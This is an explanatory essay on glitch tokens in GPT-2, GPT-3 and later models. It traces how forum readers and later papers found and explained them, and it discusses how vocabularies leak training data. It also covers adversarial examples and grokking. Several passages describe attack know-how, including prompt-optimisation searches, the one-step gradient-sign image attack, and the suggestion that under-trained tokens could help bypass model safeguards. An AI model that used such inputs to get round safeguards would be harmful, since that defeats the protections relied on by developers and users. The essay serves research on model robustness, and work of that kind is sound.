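Most of these identifications rest on web searches, which show where a string appears now, not where the tokenizer's builders encountered it. The method works well for a string as distinctive as "PsyNetMessage" but badly for short ones. A search for "cffffcc" turned up a YouTube playlist, which a parent among the readers suggested a small child had created by pressing buttons at random. An image search for "ーン", a pair of Japanese characters that ends many loanwords, turned up a cartoon horse-girl whose name ends that way.

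Watkins later reported in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* that a forum member known as nostalgebraist had looked through the publicly accessible 20 per cent of the text used to build the vocabulary and found mangled log files connected with Puzzle & Dragons. This was better evidence than any web search could provide, because it showed that the game's strings were in that text.

A later search of OpenWebText settled another case, a family of tokens made of "ÃÂ" repeated 2, 4, 8 or more times, which Rumbelow and Watkins had been unable to explain. Byte-pair encoding would produce this doubling, because it can join a frequent string to a copy of itself and then repeat the step. The search found 9,468 instances of a 64-character version, all from archive.org, with about 200,000 such characters on one page. This token therefore did appear in text resembling GPT-2's training data, even if only as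 noise.

Readers kept adding to the third post after publication. One asked why the authors had set aside a Japanese token meaning "thirty-one", and suggested a link to the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins. Watkins replied that he had been compiling the post until 4:30 in the morning and wanted to finish so the pair could get "back to more serious work". On 26 February another reader connected the chain to the rest of the list. Puzzle & Dragons had run a promotion in Japan with a Baskin-Robbins dungeon, and seven of its characters or items had names beginning with "thirty-one".

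Watkins evidently regarded the tracing as a diversion, but it gave outsiders their most direct evidence of the mismatch between the two collections of text. It showed that the strings came from logs, shop pages and counting threads, where a few names appear many times.

The tracing also made some answers less eerie. When asked to repeat "ForgeModLoader", davinci-instruct-beta kept giving its name as Steve. A commenter pointed out that Minecraft's default character is called Steve. The model had apparently associated the string with the name from text about the game, although it couldn't repeat the string.

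### Experiments in the comments

Some of the best work in the thread took only a few lines. One participant could not understand why ChatGPT cut the ending "ertodd" from some invented words and repeated others in full. Running the words through the tokenizer gave the answer:

| String | How the tokenizer splits it | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| " aertodd" | " a", "ertodd" | a |
| " qwertyertodd" | " q", "wer", "ty", "ertodd" | qwerty |
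| " etertodd" | " e", "ter", "t", "odd" | etertodd |
| " repeatertodd" | " repe", "ater", "t", "odd" | repeatertodd |

ChatGPT dropped the ending only when "ertodd" was a single token. The letters are the same in all four strings, so this comparison isolates the cause better than most of the examples in the first post.

Another reader thought he had found evidence against the tokenizer's role. Text-davinci-003 answered "disperse" when "SolidGoldMagikarp" had a space in front of it. He then removed the space, which changes how the tokenizer splits the string, and still got a wrong answer, "solid sectarian". This probably happened because the altered string still contained a glitch token, "GoldMagikarp", which has its own entry in the vocabulary. The model would then have read "Solid" correctly and failed on the rest.

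Other readers extended the list. One wrote a script that sent tokens to text-curie-001, a smaller GPT-3 model, and recorded each one the model failed to repeat at the first attempt. The script found "herical" and "oreAnd". "herical" is a fragment of words such as "spherical", so it may belong with the "merely confused" tokens. Another reader listed the 1,000 tokens nearest the centroid in LLaMA, a Meta model with a different vocabulary. The list began with punctuation marks, digits and single letters, so the method that had exposed GPT-J's glitch tokens did not transfer directly to LLaMA.

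A reader ran a more critical test, trying about 55 of the listed strings on text-davinci-003. He typed each one five times, separated by spaces. The model usually repeated the string, defined it or continued with suitable code, and he judged only four strings truly anomalous. One of the authors replied that davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0 would show many more.

The test probably understated the problem, because the reader accepted any understandable definition, even a wrong one. "TPPStreamerBot" passed even though the model defined the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. The spaces may also have helped the model by making the tokenizer split the later copies into ordinary pieces that revealed the spelling. "ertodd", which stays whole after a space, was the string he found most anomalous.

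He also found that "ForgeModLoader" produced normal text without quotation marks and abnormal text with them. Whether a string counted as a glitch token therefore depended partly on how the tester typed the request, which the published list could not show.

### Mistakes that readers caught

In a footnote to the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins accused OpenAI of stating on its website that all its GPT token embeddings had length 1, which they called "blatantly untrue". A commenter asked how their results could show this. OpenAI's statement turned out to concern a separate product, models that turn a whole passage into one list of numbers so that a program can compare passages. Those lists do have length 1, but they have nothing to do with the table in which GPT-3 looks up its tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins had never seen that table. They added that the comments had cleared this up, but left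 the accusation in place.

The authors had also missed the 2019 paper on universal adversarial triggers. Someone who skimmed that paper found nothing in it like " SolidGoldMagikarp", so the overlap was apparently with the prompt generation method, not the tokens. A referee who knew the field would probably have pointed this paper out before publication.

The method also got a technical improvement. Rumbelow and Watkins had found that longer target outputs took much more computing. A reader pointed out that one run of the model on the prompt followed by the whole target t₁ … tₘ is enough, because the model predicts the next token at every position:

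log p(t₁ … tₘ | prompt) = Σₖ log p(tₖ | prompt, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

Every term on the right comes out of the same run. The search can then adjust the prompt to increase the sum.

Readers also questioned entries on the list. One asked what was weird about "天", an ordinary character meaning "sky" or "heaven", which ChatGPT repeated and defined without difficulty. An author answered that davinci-instruct-beta returned "Tiān", its pronunciation, and called it an edge case. A model that gives the right pronunciation has learned something about the character, so "天" is a poor example of an untrained token.

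### Results that others could not reproduce

The reader who could not reproduce the insults had been testing ChatGPT instead of davinci-instruct-beta. That model was easy to miss because OpenAI's playground showed it only after the user clicked "Show more models". The failed attempt therefore doesn't refute the original result, but the reader had to ask which prompts and which model had produced the strange answers.

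When he asked ChatGPT what "龍喚士" was, it requested more context, which looked like one of the evasions in the catalogue. He then asked it to repeat his question, and it returned only "What is?", so it had apparently read the question without the name. Asking for clarification is a sensible reply to a question with a missing word, so at least some of the apparent evasions can be explained without a motive.

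Missing words can also explain some of the odd substitutions. A participant asked ChatGPT to repeat a limerick's opening line about "a Mechdragon from New Orleans", and it replaced "Mechdragon" with "person". In another test, it repeated "2+5=ertodd" as "2+5=7". When he used an ordinary blank instead of "ertodd", ChatGPT also filled in 7, so the sum alone was enough to prompt the answer.

Nobody outside OpenAI could take such tests much further. A reader proposed moving a token's embedding slightly in many directions and asking the model to repeat the token each time. If the model succeeded with the shifted embeddings, the fault would be confined to a small region around the original. But the test requires the model's weights, and OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT only as services.

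OpenAI could also change its services at any time. When ChatGPT suddenly recovered on 14 February, Watkins at first thought OpenAI had fixed it, but in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (January 2024) he wrote that he had come to doubt this. Whatever the reason, anyone who tried the post's examples on ChatGPT after that day would not have seen the fault.

### The " petertodd" posts

Watkins became interested in the token " petertodd" after he made one of his standard requests less polite by adding "immediately!" In response, davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing was fair in this world of madness.

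Twelve prompts applied to 133 weird tokens give 1,596 completions, before any repeats. If one completion in 1,000 is striking by chance, a researcher should expect one or two striking ones among them. A single memorable answer is therefore a reason to run more tests, but not yet evidence that a token is special.

Watkins ran more tests for his post of 15 April 2023. He published data files, typically with 250 completions for each prompt, and included comparisons with randomly selected tokens where he thought them appropriate. This was an improvement on the hand-picked catalogue in February. When asked about the token " petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta often wrote as if the word had been "tyrant", "antagonist" or "nihilist", and many of its poems were bleak. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times, 1,042 of the poems (52 per cent) mentioned " Leilan".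 Only 12 mentioned " petertodd" itself, which is 0.6 per cent, not the 6 per cent he reported.

These counts rule out the possibility that he merely picked a few lucky examples, but they don't show that the token has a hidden meaning. A token enters a given model as the same list of numbers every time. If that list were arbitrary but happened to resemble those of hostile words, it would push the output in a hostile direction in every run, so the results would be consistent under either explanation.

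Watkins nevertheless concluded early on that "no amount of linear algebra or machine learning theory" would fully account for what he saw. Others encouraged psychological readings. One comment under the first post recommended the token to anyone interested in "Jungian shadows", Carl Jung's term for the parts of themselves that people refuse to acknowledge. Watkins presented the April post as an initial report with little analysis, but he arranged much of it around poems, stories and recurring characters, which encourages readers to interpret the output as literature.

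Some of the mystery came from missing background. In the third post, the authors wrote that Leilan, unlike many characters in Puzzle & Dragons, had no basis in traditional mythology, which made it strange that GPT-3 described her as a goddess. A reader who knew the game pointed out that Leilan is based on the red bird, one of four mythological creatures that represent Chinese constellations. The game also includes Tsukuyomi, a Japanese moon deity, so text about it could have connected Leilan with both gods and the moon. The game is only a plausible source for the association, but it is less remote than the one the authors had proposed, an archaeological site in Syria called Tell Leilan.

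The forum also tested mundane explanations. When asked for a poem about " petertodd", ChatGPT sometimes wrote one about itself, and a reader's suggestion that the word was vanishing from the prompt seemed to explain this. Rumbelow and Watkins tested the idea by leaving the subject of the poem blank. ChatGPT asked for clarification or wrote clumsy verse about emptiness, so a missing word could not be the whole explanation.

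Comparing models was more useful. A reader later checked GPT-J and found neither the same associations for " petertodd" nor anything sinister among the tokens closest to it. Watkins also stressed that the behaviour varied from model to model. This is evidence against the name itself having a fixed meaning, and suggests that much of the drama depended on how one family of models had been trained.

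### Fifteen months to a formal paper

Land and Bartolo published one of the first formal studies of glitch tokens in May 2024, fifteen months after the first post. They began with the "infamous" " SolidGoldMagikarp" and wrote that people had observed such tokens in various models but still lacked a reliable way to identify them. That fairly describes the forum's work. Its members had searched by distance from the centroid, by failed repetition and by comparing embeddings, but they had not combined these methods into one procedure and checked its error rate across many models.

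Formal research supplied that procedure. It also requires authors to define what they are looking for and compare their work with earlier research, which would have exposed the shifting boundaries of the weird list and the omission of the 2019 paper. The forum gathered information that a paper on automatic detection has little reason to pursue, because a bot's maker, a Bitcoin developer and players of a mobile game could all contribute what they knew without producing a study.

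Speed also mattered for more than priority, because if Rumbelow and Watkins had waited for a journal or conference to accept their results, ChatGPT would have stopped showing the fault before most readers could test it. Watkins subtitled his January 2024 post "The final days of open GPT-3 research", four months before Land and Bartolo's paper appeared. Much of the surviving record of the older models' answers comes from the forum, but only the later " petertodd" files let a reader calculate how common a given answer was.

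## Did the safety reading hold up?

In February 2023, readers who saw the tokens as a safety problem made several different claims. Some thought that an attacker could use them. Others took them as evidence that language models behave unpredictably whenever the input differs from their training text. Some of the praise also implied that people who follow up oddities find failures nobody was looking for. Researchers have since found under-trained tokens in many other models, so the fault was not limited to GPT-2 and GPT-3, but this doesn't show that it is harmful.

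### Finding the tokens in a model's weights

Distance from the centroid did not reliably identify glitch tokens, which lay near it in GPT-J and far from it in GPT2-xl. Land and Bartolo used a better reference point, vocabulary entries that cannot have appeared in a model's training data. Many models have such entries because developers reserve some for later use or add blank ones to reach a convenient total, as with the 143 dummy tokens that bring GPT-J's vocabulary to 50,400. A token whose embedding resembles those of the blank entries has probably had little training either.

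The procedure starts with the tokenizer alone, converting each entry to text and tokenizing that text again. If the result differs from the original entry, ordinary text can't produce that entry, so nobody can test it with a normal prompt. Entries that hold only part of a character, such as one byte of a Chinese character, also need separate treatment.

The next step uses the model's unembeddings. Training pushes the unembeddings of absent tokens in much the same direction, so Land and Bartolo average those of the known blank entries to get a reference r. They then measure how far each token i points away from it:

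Dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · r) / (|uᵢ| |r|)

This is the cosine distance, which is 0 for a token that points the same way as the reference r and 2 for one that points the opposite way. If r is (−0.8, −0.6), a token at (−1.5, −1.0) has a distance of about 0.002 and is a strong candidate for being undertrained, while one at (1.0, 0.2) has a distance of 1.90 and is almost certainly well trained.

All the unembeddings may share a large common part, which would make all tokens appear to point the same way. The loss does not penalize this shared part, because adding the same vector c to every unembedding changes every score by the same amount, c · h, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. One version of the calculation therefore estimates the shared direction and subtracts it first.

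In models with separate input and output lists, the length of the input embedding gives a second clue. If the developers use weight decay, an embedding that receives no other updates shrinks like this over T steps:

|e after| = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ |e before|

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00001, the embedding falls to about 14 per cent of its original length after 200,000 steps. Training keeps rebuilding the embeddings of ordinary tokens, so an unusually short one suggests the token was absent from the training data. Length is a less useful clue in a tied model, where training the output side keeps changing the same numbers.

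These scores only identify candidates. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2 per cent of the vocabulary, about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, and test each with three prompts designed to make the model repeat it. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1 per cent in all three. Their test is stricter about the token itself than Rumbelow and Watkins's, which looked only at the printed text. A model that spelled the string out in smaller tokens would have passed Rumbelow and Watkins's test but could fail Land and Bartolo's.

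Land and Bartolo also compared their indicators with real token counts for OLMo, whose developers published its training text. The tokens the indicators picked out were the rare ones. This is better evidence for the accepted cause than anything available in 2023.

The study covered models from several developers, including GPT-2, GPT-J and members of the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Command R families. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. That would be roughly 50 to 500 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and 256 to 2,560 in one with 256,000 entries. The figure is conservative because only the top 2 per cent of tokens reach the prompting stage.

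Land and Bartolo presented the work at EMNLP 2024, a leading conference on language processing, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award. Specialists evidently found the problem worth solving, but the award was for a detection method and does not show that they considered the tokens dangerous.

### A broader definition

How common glitch tokens are depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They ran each experiment five times at temperature 0.

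They expressed this rule as a score, the negative of the number of tasks a token passed. A token that passes all three scores −3, and any token scoring −2 or higher counts as a glitch token, so one failure is enough. They tested seven models that use three tokenizers with 182,517 entries in total, and found 7,895 glitch tokens, or about 4.3 per cent.

| Work | How it tests a token | What counts as a failure | Share of the vocabulary |
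|---|---|---|---|
| Rumbelow and Watkins | Request to repeat it | Stalling, an unrelated answer or bizarre text | About 0.26% ("truly weird") |
| Land and Bartolo | Weights, then three prompts | Probability below 1% in every prompt | Typically 0.1–1% |
| Li and colleagues | Repeating, spelling and counting | Any one failure | About 4.3% |

Li and colleagues' count probably mixes untrained tokens with ordinary ones that models spell badly, since a model can learn to use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Land and Bartolo missed most glitch tokens. The two narrower definitions agree surprisingly well.

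Li and colleagues also sorted the models' responses into five types. The most common type was spelling mistakes and random characters, which are much less dramatic than the insults and prophecies in the first post. Some answers were still very strange. When they asked text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome", which it received as a single token, the model talked about curry dishes. When they added a space before "Nitrome", the tokenizer produced different tokens and the model correctly described the game studio.

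GlitchHunter is a tool built to find glitch tokens without testing every token. It links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph, picks out clusters that may contain glitch tokens, and repeats the process. It needed 73 per cent fewer queries than an exhaustive search. Its precision, the share of flagged tokens that were glitch tokens, reached 99.44 per cent. Its average recall, the share of all glitch tokens that it found, was 63.20 per cent. It therefore missed more than a third of them on average, so a developer couldn't rely on it alone to clean a vocabulary.

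In *GlitchProber*, Zhang and Meng (2024) found that glitch tokens disturb attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of the text, and leave unusual values in the middle layers. Their tool uses these signs to detect the tokens, then corrects the abnormal values while the model is running. This could help a developer who can't replace the vocabulary, but an outside user of a closed model can't apply it.

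### Glitch tokens in newer models

OpenAI's change of vocabulary did not end the problem. GPT-4 was still misreading " davidjl" when Willison wrote about it in June 2023, four months after the problem appeared to be fixed in ChatGPT. LessWrong's index also lists a later post, named after the string "SmartyHeaderCode", on anomalous tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*Anomalous tokens in DeepSeek V3 and R1* describes a forum member's January 2025 search for glitch tokens in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them, R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. The member removed tokens with nonstandard characters, including nearly all the Chinese ones, which cut the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 70,698. The member then asked V3 to repeat each remaining token twice, with slightly different formatting, and sorted the failures by hand.

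V3 read " Nameeee" as symbols, emojis or acronyms containing an M. It often replaced "everydaycalculation" with other tools for teaching mathematics, so it had apparently learned the string's subject but not its spelling. R1 failed in a way that GPT-3 could not. Given an English glitch token alone, it often responded as if someone had asked it a specific mathematics question. Sometimes it read the token as the marker that ends its reasoning, and its output became confused and broke off.

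The search shows that DeepSeek's models have glitch tokens, but not how common they are. A reader pointed out that the results didn't show whether these models had more glitch tokens than GPT or Llama. Another found that putting a token in quotation marks had hidden some failures by changing how the tokenizer split the string. The author had also excluded nearly half the vocabulary from the search.

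OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, made it possible to search for faults in a closed model. OpenAI's accompanying account, *gpt-oss*, describes their tokenizer as an extended version of GPT-4o's, with 201,088 tokens. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) noted that GPT-5 uses the same basic vocabulary, so he could look for suspicious tokens in gpt-oss and try them on GPT-5. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

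Finke also found that embedding length can be misleading. About 936 tokens in gpt-oss had very short embeddings, mostly reserved entries and bytes that never occur in valid text. This fits the weight-decay account. But many junk tokens from Chinese gambling and adult websites had unusually long embeddings, which Finke couldn't explain. A reader warned that many factors affect the length, and that the weight-decay account assumes separate input and output lists and a particular form of decay. A search for short embeddings may therefore find tokens that never appeared in training but miss those that appeared a few times.

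*From Where Words Come* (2026) used Land and Bartolo's software to look for under-trained tokens in three coding models. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most were non-Latin words or characters. In StarCoder2, 44 per cent were variable names or parts of them. The study suggests that the detection method is still useful, but it is weaker evidence that the newest models have the fault, because all three models date from 2024.

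These findings weaken one objection from 2023, that nobody would type a string like "StreamerBot" into a chatbot by accident. Many of the glitch tokens in DeepSeek's models are words in Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. One is "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", which V3 sometimes replaced with "temperature" or a degree sign. A Cebuano speaker could use that word in an ordinary question. The tests don't show how often such users get worse answers, because they used isolated words, and a full sentence might give the model enough context to recover. But the people most likely to type a glitch token by accident are probably those who write in languages that are rare in the training text.

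### A leak more than a weapon

All the failures described above occurred in tests where someone deliberately submitted the token. The clearest practical damage in the later reports came from a different fault. *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character "极"*, by the technology publisher Efficient Ops, describes users whose generated code stopped compiling because the model had inserted a stray character. A glitch token is one that a model can't read or produce properly, but this model produced an ordinary character in the wrong place. The article gives contaminated training data and a shortcut learned by the model as possible causes, and neither would make "极" a glitch token.

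Land and Bartolo warned that under-trained tokens might help people get past a model's safeguards by giving it input unlike the text it was trained on. They also thought robustness to strange input was becoming more important as developers connected models to tools and outside documents. Users rarely type strings from server logs, but a model that searches files and web pages could retrieve one without anyone choosing to submit it.

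The best-supported security concern is that the tokens reveal information about how a company built its model. Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked several GPT models to translate each one and name its language. He asked each model about each token four times. If a model translates such a token correctly, the token almost certainly appeared in its training data, because the token's number gives no hint of its meaning. The models recognised some of the tokens and failed on many others. As a control, he gave the same strings to Claude 4, which has a different developer, and it always answered correctly.

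He concluded from this that OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 and gpt-oss families on phrases from adult websites. The evidence that the models were trained on these phrases is strong, but it doesn't show which pages the phrases came from. The models could have learned them from code repositories, some of which contain lists of phrases banned for content moderation. Tokens that the models recognised tended to have more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub (the rank correlation was 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Finke acknowledged that strings common on GitHub may simply be common everywhere.

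One reader asked why anyone should care that a model had seen phrases from adult sites. The answer was that OpenAI would probably have wanted to remove them, so finding them suggests that its filters could be better. A critic replied that filtering out unwanted words makes a model more ignorant without making it more moral. OpenAI says it filtered the gpt-oss training text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and a few phrases from adult sites don't show that this filter failed at its main task.

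A vocabulary can also leak information even if nobody tests the model. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, asked whether an outsider could tell from a vocabulary that its developers had used a particular dataset to build the tokenizer. Rare tokens are the most informative, because a rare string gets an entry only if some source repeats it often enough. If p₁ is the probability that a token gets an entry when the developers used the dataset, and p₀ the probability when they didn't, finding the token in the vocabulary adds this much evidence:

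w = log(p₁ / p₀)

A username might have a p₁ of 0.9 and a p₀ of 0.01, which gives a weight of 4.5. An ordinary word might have 0.999 and 0.99, which gives a weight of 0.009, so the username is about 500 times as informative. Forum readers had reasoned the same way when they traced " SolidGoldMagikarp" to a counting forum, but they didn't measure the strength of the evidence.

Jain and colleagues estimate what a typical vocabulary would contain by training "shadow" tokenizers. Their method was more accurate than one that measured only how much the two vocabularies overlapped. They also report that, at the vocabulary sizes companies use, an attacker who adapts to existing defences can still get evidence about the tokenizer's training text. That text may differ from the model's training text, as it did for the glitch tokens.

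This supports a modest version of the security reading. The leak could embarrass a company or help a copyright owner show that the company had used a dataset. Those harms are less serious than the dangers readers usually have in mind when they call something an AI safety problem.

### How developers could prevent it

Most of the prevention takes little work if it happens before training. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing the tokenizer's training text in the same way as the model's, and making sure the two datasets match. They also recommend converting every vocabulary entry to text and back, then checking a small trial model for under-trained tokens before training the full one.

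*From Where Words Come* points to overfitting to large code repositories. Suppose one repository contains a variable name 10,000 times, while another word appears five times in each of 500 repositories, or 2,500 times. Standard byte-pair encoding counts occurrences, so it favours the variable name. A tokenizer that accounted for the number of repositories would favour the word, which is much more likely to appear again in text the model processes.

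*MUTANT* (2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model, trained with tokenizers of similar size built from the same text. The tokenizers shared the first 90 per cent of their vocabulary. One filled the rest with more word fragments, as is usual, and the other with sequences of several words. Following Land and Bartolo, the researchers then added dummy tokens that never occurred in training and looked for real tokens with similar embeddings. The version with multi-word entries had far fewer of these tokens. They are only likely glitch tokens, because the researchers identified them by their embeddings, and one small model can't show that the design would work as well in a large one.

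Removing a glitch token after training is hard because the tokenizer may then produce other glitch tokens. If OpenAI had deleted " SolidGoldMagikarp" from GPT-3's vocabulary, the tokenizer would have split the string into smaller pieces, one of which could have been "GoldMagikarp", also a glitch token. Developers would have to remove the chain of intermediate merges until only well-trained pieces remained. *From Where Words Come* suggests that keeping the long strings out of the vocabulary from the start also prevents many of the intermediate ones.

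Finke recommended excluding uncommon strings from vocabularies and thought this might make models slightly cheaper to run. Developers were still releasing models with such tokens in 2025, which suggests that they saw little harm in them or didn't check. Either explanation would support part of the early criticism, because the method for finding these tokens was public by then and fixing the problem before training takes very little work.

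### How models handle unfamiliar input

A later review of the first post on LessWrong defended the more general claim that the tokens show how alien a language model can seem when its input is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything it was trained on. The reviewer accepted that the mechanism was well understood and that newer models had mostly lost the original behaviour. In ordinary conversation, people easily forget that they are not talking to a human, but a human who met an unknown written symbol would not usually respond by spelling out a message about a world of madness.

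The reviewer then connected this to mesa-optimizers, hypothetical AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training and pursue them in new situations. Some people dismiss that idea because it sounds like science fiction, but the reviewer answered that " SolidGoldMagikarp" happened even though it sounded like science fiction too.

This is a good reply to anyone whose only objection is that the prediction sounds strange, but it is poor evidence for the prediction because plenty of strange ideas are false. Glitch tokens show that a model can produce odd text when part of its input has no learned meaning. Nothing in the tests suggests that the models were pursuing a goal.

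In the earlier copying experiment, GPT-J had no trouble copying unfamiliar strings made of well-trained parts. The glitch tokens therefore show that unfamiliar input can make a model fail badly, but not that it usually does.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness, which the reviewer acknowledged. A reader can break an unknown symbol into lines and curves, but a model can't do the same with a token. The reviewer defended the comparison by pointing to people who gain sight or hearing late in life and don't start calling someone a banana. But those people can stay silent or ask for help, while the GPT-3 models had to continue the text. Rumbelow and Watkins had also picked out the models' oddest continuations. Li and colleagues' tally of symptoms gives a less dramatic picture.

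The reviewer's warning about hindsight is stronger. Once someone explains that the tokens were almost absent from training, the failures seem obvious. The reviewer asked what else might seem bizarre beforehand and unsurprising afterwards. Scherlis's work supports the warning, because he guessed the cause in 2021 but didn't predict that later models would be unable to repeat the tokens.

Glitch tokens came as a surprise, which matters for safety testing because developers can only write tests for failures they have imagined. But the surprise doesn't help them tell which unknown failures are dangerous, and this one turned out to be mild. To judge how worried to be about the next surprise, they would need a list of past ones that includes their consequences.

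### Finding failures by accident

The tokens also became an example in a dispute about interpretability research. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a forum essay from August 2023, argues that studying the insides of models is usually a poor way to make AI safer. It argues that interpretability mostly explains behaviour people have already discovered by other means, and that researchers rely too much on serendipity. Its author admitted to erring towards overly strong claims to provoke discussion.

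Yet the essay lists the tokens among its "honorable mentions", in a section on using interpretability to interest people in AI safety. Its author thought that showing people strange failures makes them realise a model can produce unexpected results. The essay adds that interpretability tools might help testers find problems that test sets and human adversaries would miss.

The case is useful for outreach because anyone can understand that a chatbot should be able to repeat a word. But the example is vivid partly because it is unusual, so an audience could come away thinking that models often answer simple requests with insults. It may also conclude that the danger has passed once the company fixes the fault.

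The point about finding new problems has better support. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the odd strings among the embeddings before they knew of any failure. This is a counterexample to the essay's general criticism that interpretability explains things only after the fact.

A sceptic can reply that nobody needed to look inside the model. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, described the simplest check as asking the model to repeat a string and nothing else. The search of DeepSeek's vocabulary used this kind of check, without the model's weights, and took about a day. The essay makes a similar comparison with adversarial attacks, where researchers had found effective ways to defeat the safety training of leading models without interpreting their internals.

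But people ran that simple check on DeepSeek's models because they already knew what to look for. GPT-2's vocabulary had been public for years, and there is no sign that anyone tested whether models could repeat every token in it before late 2022. The test did not require the weights, but Rumbelow and Watkins got the idea for it from them. It is possible that janus found the failure without using the weights.

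The essay's more serious objection is that people who study models out of curiosity can't spend that time on work aimed at a known danger. It points out that 14 of 16 projects at the end of one training course in June 2023 were about interpretability, and that interpretability hackathons run by one organisation drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. If so many people were already doing such work, one lucky result would not justify sending more people into it.

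*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to a related view, that it is better to improve AI systems now and analyze them more deeply later. It suggests that even people who prefer to wait should hope someone else is willing to do the analysis. This supports having some researchers follow their curiosity, but doesn't establish how many should.

The glitch tokens aren't enough to estimate that number either, because nobody knows how many similar investigations found nothing. The method is productive if one in 20 investigations uncovers a new kind of failure, but probably not if only one in 2,000 does, unless some of the failures are serious. The episode is also an imperfect example of undirected research, because Rumbelow and Watkins had a definite aim and stopped to investigate a result that looked wrong. It supports giving researchers on planned projects time to follow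 up anomalies, which costs much less than funding research with no specific aim.

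## Is a lag of days unusual?

Glitch tokens were read as a safety problem about a week after the first public report of them. Three other neural network anomalies give some idea of whether that is fast. It took up to a year for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, although a classifier gets them wrong. It took up to 15 months for grokking, the sudden and very late generalisation of small networks. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on one narrow bad habit makes it harmful on many other subjects, and its finders presented it as a safety problem on the first day.

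### The dating rule

The lag begins with the first public text that describes the abnormal behaviour. A tweet or workshop paper counts, but private notes and later recollections don't. Scherlis's document on GPT-2's embeddings doesn't count as the start for glitch tokens, because it described a pattern in the weights but no abnormal behaviour.

The first safety reading is the earliest text found that explicitly connects the anomaly to AI risks or to work on AI safety. A text doesn't qualify just because it calls the anomaly a flaw or appears on a site about alignment. An explanation is adequate if it correctly predicts something beyond the original observation, even if it leaves questions open. A mitigation is any reported change that makes the effect weaker or rarer.

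### Adversarial examples

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and six colleagues, some of them at Google, released *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest changes to correctly classified images that would make a network misclassify them. Their method resembles the prompt search that led to the discovery of the glitch tokens, because both keep the network's weights fixed while an algorithm adjusts the input.

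Altering an image fooled every network in the study, and this worked for every image tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images, so the fault couldn't be an accident of one training run.

The early reactions showed more surprise than worry. In May 2014, mikejuk called the result "frankly astonishing" in a Slashdot item, *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, and wrote that every deep network had "blind spots". Scherlis later used almost the same term for ChatGPT's failure, but under the rule neither use counts as a safety reading.

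*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, dated 13 November, takes a more deflationary view. On this view, the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do", because even ten million training images leave big gaps around each image and training doesn't require the network's answers to stay constant across small changes.

In December 2014 Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on the first paper, and colleagues offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014). They began with the simplest classifier, which multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a small change η to the image, the score becomes

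w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight, which increases the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.01, each pixel adds only 0.001, but together they add 0.784. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.028, which is 28 times less. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so larger images are more vulnerable to this attack.

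For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss J in place of the weights:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. One gradient calculation gives the whole change. The explanation is adequate under the rule because it correctly predicts that this crude one-step attack works.

The same paper contains the earliest wording here that meets the rule for a safety reading. It calls the flaw "an opportunity to fix it" and credits two other groups with first steps toward "designing models that resist adversarial perturbation". This wording only just qualifies, because it concerns making models robust and names no accident or attacker. Under a rule that required a specific harm, the earliest text would be a different one.

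Szegedy's team had already tried mixing altered images into the training set, which helped somewhat. Goodfellow and colleagues instead built the attack into the loss, so that training penalised errors on the original and altered images together. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), this cut one network's error rate on altered handwritten digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Such training may just shift the adversarial examples elsewhere, a doubt raised in the November notes that this figure doesn't remove. No model that resisted such attacks had yet kept the best available accuracy on ordinary images.

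### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) reported the effect in *Grokking*, a paper for a workshop on mathematical reasoning at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Most of them worked at OpenAI. The workshop was on 7 May 2021, according to a message in the chat archive of the Lean community (2021), which develops software for checking proofs.

They trained small networks to fill in tables for operations such as division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic in which the count returns to 0 after 96. The networks received each number as a meaningless symbol, so they had to learn its properties from the equations.

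The most striking run is in the longer version from January 2022 (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The network was trained on half of the roughly 9,300 possible division problems. It answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of solving the rest until step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000 it solved nearly all of them. Anyone who stopped the run after 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

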